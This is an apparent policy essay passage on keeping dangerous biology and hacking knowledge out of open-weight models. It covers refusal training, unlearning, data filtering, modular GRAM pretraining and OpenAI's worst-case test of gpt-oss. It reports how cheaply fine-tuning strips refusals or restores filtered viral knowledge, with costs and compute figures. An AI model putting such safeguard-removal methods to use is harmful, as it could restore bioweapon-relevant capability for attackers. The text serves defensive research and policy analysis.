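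A direct test would put an attacker and a defender on the same network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. With no defence, the attacking model captured all six targets on a network of six machines and 20 of 30 on a network of 30 machines. Claude Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini then each defended these networks using three different strategies. Under each strategy, the two models denied the attacker the same share of targets, though at very different costs. If that holds on larger networks, the choice of strategy matters more than having the strongest model, and an open model a few months behind the frontier would often be good enough.

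## Removing dangerous knowledge before a model is released

Attack and defence are hard to separate in a finished model, so a developer could try to publish one that never learned the dangerous knowledge or has had it removed. Most of this work concerns biology, where the fear is that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Much of the relevant knowledge is in a fairly small set of scientific papers and genetic data.

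Developers can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or forget dangerous material, filter that material out of the training data, or confine it to one part of the network and delete that part before release. If the weights are open, anyone who downloads the model can train it further, which is a difficulty for all three methods.

### Refusals and unlearning

Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves its dangerous knowledge in place, which is why researchers could undo Llama 2's refusals for under $200. AISI reports that safeguards still barely hindered its 2026 cyber tests of open models.

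Unlearning is further training meant to remove a finished model's knowledge of one subject while keeping the rest. One version, called circuit breaking, scrambles the internal signals that texts on the unwanted subject produce. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed to withstand hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that in later tests the method resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged unrelated abilities.

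O'Brien and colleagues also found that harmless fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. A hospital that adapted such a model to its own paperwork could therefore accidentally restore the suppressed knowledge. The usual explanation is that training a finished model changes its behaviour only superficially and leaves the knowledge in place, and almost any further training disturbs that change.

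### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model that had never been trained on the dangerous material would be harder to corrupt. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in what the researchers had removed from the training text.

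The strictest filter dropped any document that contained two or more terms from a list of suspect words, which removed about 8.4% of the main training documents. A gentler version sent those documents to a small classifier trained to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology, and dropped only the ones the classifier flagged. Even when the researchers applied the classifier throughout, the filtering added less than 1% to the computing power used in training.

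To measure the effect without handling real weapons knowledge, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test on related but harmless biology. The test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

| | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General knowledge |
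|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strictest filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the two biology tests, and the strictly filtered model did about that well on the harder version. It was almost as good as before at everything else.

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on scientific text about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back. This is the best published result for a safeguard inside an open-weight language model.

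Data filtering is less reassuring given how little money it can take to defeat. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single H200, or about $50. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand. They place more hope in the shortage of good data. The test they used and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much harder.

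#### Knowledge supplied at run time

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using documents that a user supplies. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary, because they could still read and reason. Circuit breaking did impair their use of the summaries, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

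O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little, because someone who can find the right paper could simply read it. This is reasonable for a 6.9-billion-weight model answering one question from one summary, but less so for an agent that can search for hundreds of papers and combine them. The 2026 open models are much closer to such an agent.

The researchers also tried teaching a model false biology, because they expected wrong beliefs to be harder to correct than missing knowledge. This failed, and sometimes raised the model's score. Filtering has also done poorly against bad behaviour. Models trained on text without toxic material were sometimes easier to provoke than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that filtering suits precise facts, which come from a small share of the documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or willingness to help with harm from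 almost anywhere.

### Evo 2 and the viral genomes

Specialised biology models offer a cleaner test because their training data consists of labelled sequences, so a developer can leave out whole categories. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, learned to predict the next letter in genetic sequences, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* describes training on 9 trillion DNA base pairs, the units of genetic code. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, the developers left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. As expected, the model performed badly on human viruses.

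Two teams then tested whether fine-tuning could restore what the exclusion had removed. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, used four H100s to fine-tune the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 on 110 viral genomes. The model became much better at predicting those genomes, but its advantage over a control on viruses it had not seen was small and not statistically significant. On a separate prediction task relevant to misuse, involving an unseen virus, it scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing, while an existing specialised tool scored 0.8. An attacker would have gained little from restoring Evo 2 this way that a narrower tool didn't already offer.

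Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, ran longer fine-tuning attacks on Evo 2. After 28.9 H100-hours, the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Some recovery took less than one H100-hour. The recovery carried over to closely related viruses and much less to distant ones. They also found some useful signal inside Evo 2 before any fine-tuning, so excluding viral data had hidden part of the ability without removing it.

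Neither team could say what Evo 2 could have done without the exclusion, because there is no unfiltered version to compare it with. Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers at AISI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, avoided this problem in October 2026 by training matched pairs of protein models, with and without viral data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights.

Filtering worked better on the larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model gained 0.196 in correlation when predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while a filtered one gained only 0.071. On other proteins the two gained almost the same amount, 0.232 and 0.231. Most of the gain on viral proteins therefore depended on training on viral data.

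Fine-tuning on the missing data still restored the performance. The most expensive case, a model with 3 billion weights, took 12 to 20 H100-hours, or $47 to $79. Fine-tuning also slightly reduced the model's performance on non-viral proteins, but by far less than it improved performance on viral ones.

These experiments measure how well a model predicts sequences, not whether its predictions can be used to make anything. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects such scores to biological risk. They also trained each model only once, and the model family they used was already relatively weak on viral proteins. The finding that matters for policy is probably the low price, and only a very large error in the $79 figure would change that finding.

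### Isolating a capability so that it can be left out

Filtering gives the developer one model with a fixed set of abilities. A vaccine laboratory that needs advanced virology would have to use the same model as members of the public who don't, or the developer would have to pay for two training runs. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which AE Studio, an AI company, developed with Anthropic. Each layer of the network has a large core, which is always on, and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module predict its text together. The module always learns from the result, but the core learns only some of the time (half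 the time in the main experiment). On general text, the core always learns, and the training program occasionally switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without one.

The knowledge therefore ends up mostly in the module. To publish a model without virology, the developer deletes the virology module from the file. Users can't switch the module back on, though they can try to train the ability in again.

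The researchers scored models by *compute ratio*. Suppose an ordinary model trains for *S* steps on all the data, and it had already reached the modified model's error on some subject by step *s*. Then

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{s}{S}$$

A ratio of 1 means the modified model performs as well on the subject as the ordinary one, and 0.5 means it performs as well as the ordinary one did halfway through training.

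The first GRAM experiment used children's stories sorted into 48 topics. A tiny model with four topics in removable modules scored 0.95 on the topics it kept, against 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. In one configuration, it scored 0.61 on a topic it had dropped, against 0.65 with filtering. The larger experiment used models with 800 million weights and four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. One GRAM training run matched five separate runs on filtered data. An unlearning method looked effective until fine-tuning restored most of what the model had lost.

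GRAM's most useful advantage over filtering is that it works better when labels are missing. Sorting trillions of words into dangerous and harmless is expensive and always incomplete, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warned in *Beyond Data Filtering* that even a small amount of mislabelled text could teach a large model something dangerous. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half their data, filtering let much of the sensitive material through, and the removed subjects scored 0.85, compared with 0.60 under GRAM. The researchers think that once a module has begun to specialise, similar unlabelled text continues to update mostly that module.

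The evidence for this method has limits. A model that scores 0.60 still knows something about the removed subject, and a large model at 0.60 may know more than a small one at 1. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their bigger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They used only about half a million tokens for the hostile fine-tuning, some 600 times fewer than *Deep Ignorance* used, and describe this as a limited adversary. Their largest model had 5 billion weights, and nobody yet knows how turning such a model into a chatbot affects the separation. Anthropic has not used the method in its products.

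A simpler method did nearly as well as GRAM. The developer trains a base model on filtered data, then trains a small add-on for each sensitive subject and keeps the add-ons private. Unlike GRAM's modules, the add-ons interfered with one another when the researchers switched on several at once, but a developer who wants to publish only the base model doesn't need to combine them.

Either design is attractive for open defensive models because one training run can serve two audiences. The developer could publish the version without virology and offer the full version to laboratories through vetted access programs like those Anthropic and OpenAI already run for cybersecurity.

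### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer still has to decide whether a particular model is safe to publish. Testing the version it plans to release doesn't settle this, because an attacker will change the model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an adversary who couldn't train such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, good data and a chip budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars.

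They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which did not lower its scores on general benchmarks. For biology, they trained it further on specialist data and taught it to make better use of a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges. They used the methods OpenAI uses on its own reasoning models, which few outsiders could have matched at the time.

The biology model improved a good deal, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model, on every internal biology test but one, where it scored one point higher. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell short of its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. In outside tests by SecureBio, the biology model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. The cyber model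 barely improved. It failed every simulated network attack unless it had hints, mostly because of general weaknesses such as mismanaging its time and giving up on promising approaches. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed these results and concluded that even this tuning had not brought the model to the High level.

Partial filtering seems to have had little effect on gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered the model's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that it still scored about the same on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, removing nearly all of the data had a large effect. The gpt-oss result may also mean that an attacker would gain little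 by restoring the removed half, though OpenAI did not test that.

The method is clearly better than counting how often a model refuses, and I would expect any serious release test to include it. Its result in this case is dated because the comparison was with models from mid-2025. The comparison also understated what the rival open models could do, because OpenAI did not give them the same treatment. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open models to the High level without any single release looking like a large step. They thought even small open models might get there if progress continued at a similar pace.

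### Why biology may suit this better than cybersecurity

In biology, a capable open model may give the attacker a lasting advantage. In Anthropic's reply to the July letter, Amodei argues that building a defence against a new virus takes years. Black and colleagues add that an attacker can tolerate failure, because a weapon that doesn't work does the attacker little harm, while people can die if a vaccine doesn't work. A model that is usually wrong and occasionally right may therefore be more useful to the attacker than to the vaccine developer.

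The argument for removing dangerous knowledge has limits. Making a virus takes laboratory skill as well as information, and OpenAI's modified model was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Many of the defences that Buterin favours, such as air filters and wastewater monitoring, also work against a virus nobody has seen before. But none of these defences depends on publishing the dangerous knowledge, so the argument for leaving it out still holds.

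Leaving out dangerous knowledge hurts defenders less in biology than it would in cybersecurity, because much useful work doesn't need it. For example, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, used Evo 2 to detect antimicrobial resistance in mixed samples of genetic material, although the model's training data had excluded human viruses. People who study those viruses lose the most. Black and colleagues give the example of designing vaccine components, where speed matters most during an epidemic. Because the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make weapons, as Roland and colleagues note, no filter or module can cleanly separate the two.

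Vaccine laboratories are few and easy to identify, and they can restore much of the knowledge that filtering removes. They could apply for an unfiltered model, give a filtered one their own papers at run time, or fine-tune it on viral data for the price of a restaurant meal. Because fine-tuning is so cheap, filtering is a small nuisance for a competent laboratory but also a weak barrier against attackers. Restoring the knowledge still takes skill and access to data, which a university virology department is more likely to have than a lone criminal. It is getting easier, though. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering slows or deters adversaries without blocking them, and that AI coding tools now help people remove such safeguards.

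Removing dangerous knowledge is poorly suited to cybersecurity. The field has many defenders, most of whom are not on any list of vetted users, and they need the dangerous knowledge, since the systems in DARPA's contest usually had to trigger a flaw before they could repair it. Hacking ability is also harder to locate in the training data. A developer can remove papers on attack techniques, but a model that programs and reasons well can work out a great deal of hacking from ordinary code, which a coding model has to be trained on. OpenAI's results support this, since the cyber model failed mostly for lack of general competence, which every developer is trying to improve. Moonshot said that it had cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, yet AISI found the model about level with Mythos 5.

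GRAM isolated cybersecurity about as well as virology, but the experiment measured how well the model predicted the text of cybersecurity papers. A model could become worse at that without losing any of its skill at breaking into a network.

### How many chips would it take?

The experiments suggest that limits on large-scale computing would hardly make it harder to restore removed knowledge at the sizes researchers have tested. The table converts each experiment to the time needed on 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring, assuming that the work divides evenly among the chips. The *Deep Ignorance* attack used H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, so its time is comparable.

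| Attack | Chip-hours | Approximate cost | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues: one full run against a filtered language model | About 10 | $50 | 40 minutes |
| Maiwald and colleagues: full recovery, largest protein model | 12–20 | $47–79 | 45–75 minutes |
| Wei and colleagues: partial recovery, Evo 2 | 28.9 | $116 | Under 2 hours |
| Wallace and colleagues: assumed budget of $1 million | 250,000 | $1 million | Nearly 2 years |

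The last two rows use Maiwald and colleagues' price of $4 per H100-hour. The formula for training operations leads to the same conclusion. Fine-tuning a 6.9-billion-weight model on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, nearly 800 times below the 10<sup>22</sup> at which MIRI would start to require approval. Any threshold low enough to cover this fine-tuning would also cover a hospital's thirteen H100s, which can perform that many operations in about a quarter of an hour at peak speed.

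A limit on cluster size would affect only an adversary with a million-dollar budget. If clusters of up to 128 chips were exempt, such a group could spend that money in 81 days. Under MIRI's cap of 16 chips, it would take almost two years.

Larger models might change this. In the protein experiments, a model 20 times bigger took roughly 50 times as much computing power to restore. If the computing power needed grew only in proportion to size from 3 billion weights upward, a trillion-weight model would need about 4,000 to 6,700 H100-hours, or around two days on 128 chips. If it kept rising at the faster rate, the model would need about 33,000 hours, or 11 days, at a cost of over $130,000. That would put off a lone criminal, but a state or a rich group could easily pay it. These estimates extrapolate from protein models more than 300 times smaller, so they are accurate to an order of magnitude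 at best.

Limits on large clusters do more to stop an attacker from training a model without the filter. Training gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which 128 H100s running at half their peak speed would need two and a half years to perform. Few small groups could train an unfiltered equivalent under such a limit. Most would have to restore the missing knowledge to a filtered model or find an unfiltered one that somebody else has published.

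The easiest way around filtering is to find a comparable open model that wasn't filtered. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, another open model already scored at or near its level on most of OpenAI's biology tests. Filtering protects the public only to the extent that every developer of comparable open models does it, including the Chinese laboratories that publish the strongest ones. Chip controls can reduce the number of such models or delay them, but they can't make a developer filter its data.

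The experiments suggest that the data is a better place for a control. The protein models' ability with a family of viruses came mostly from training on that family, so keeping a small set of sequences from the public could have a real effect. However, most of the relevant sequences are already public, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily evaluate what a model might gain from data that a state or company keeps to itself. A restriction would work best on sequences that scientists have not yet collected, and vaccine researchers would be among the first who had to apply for them.
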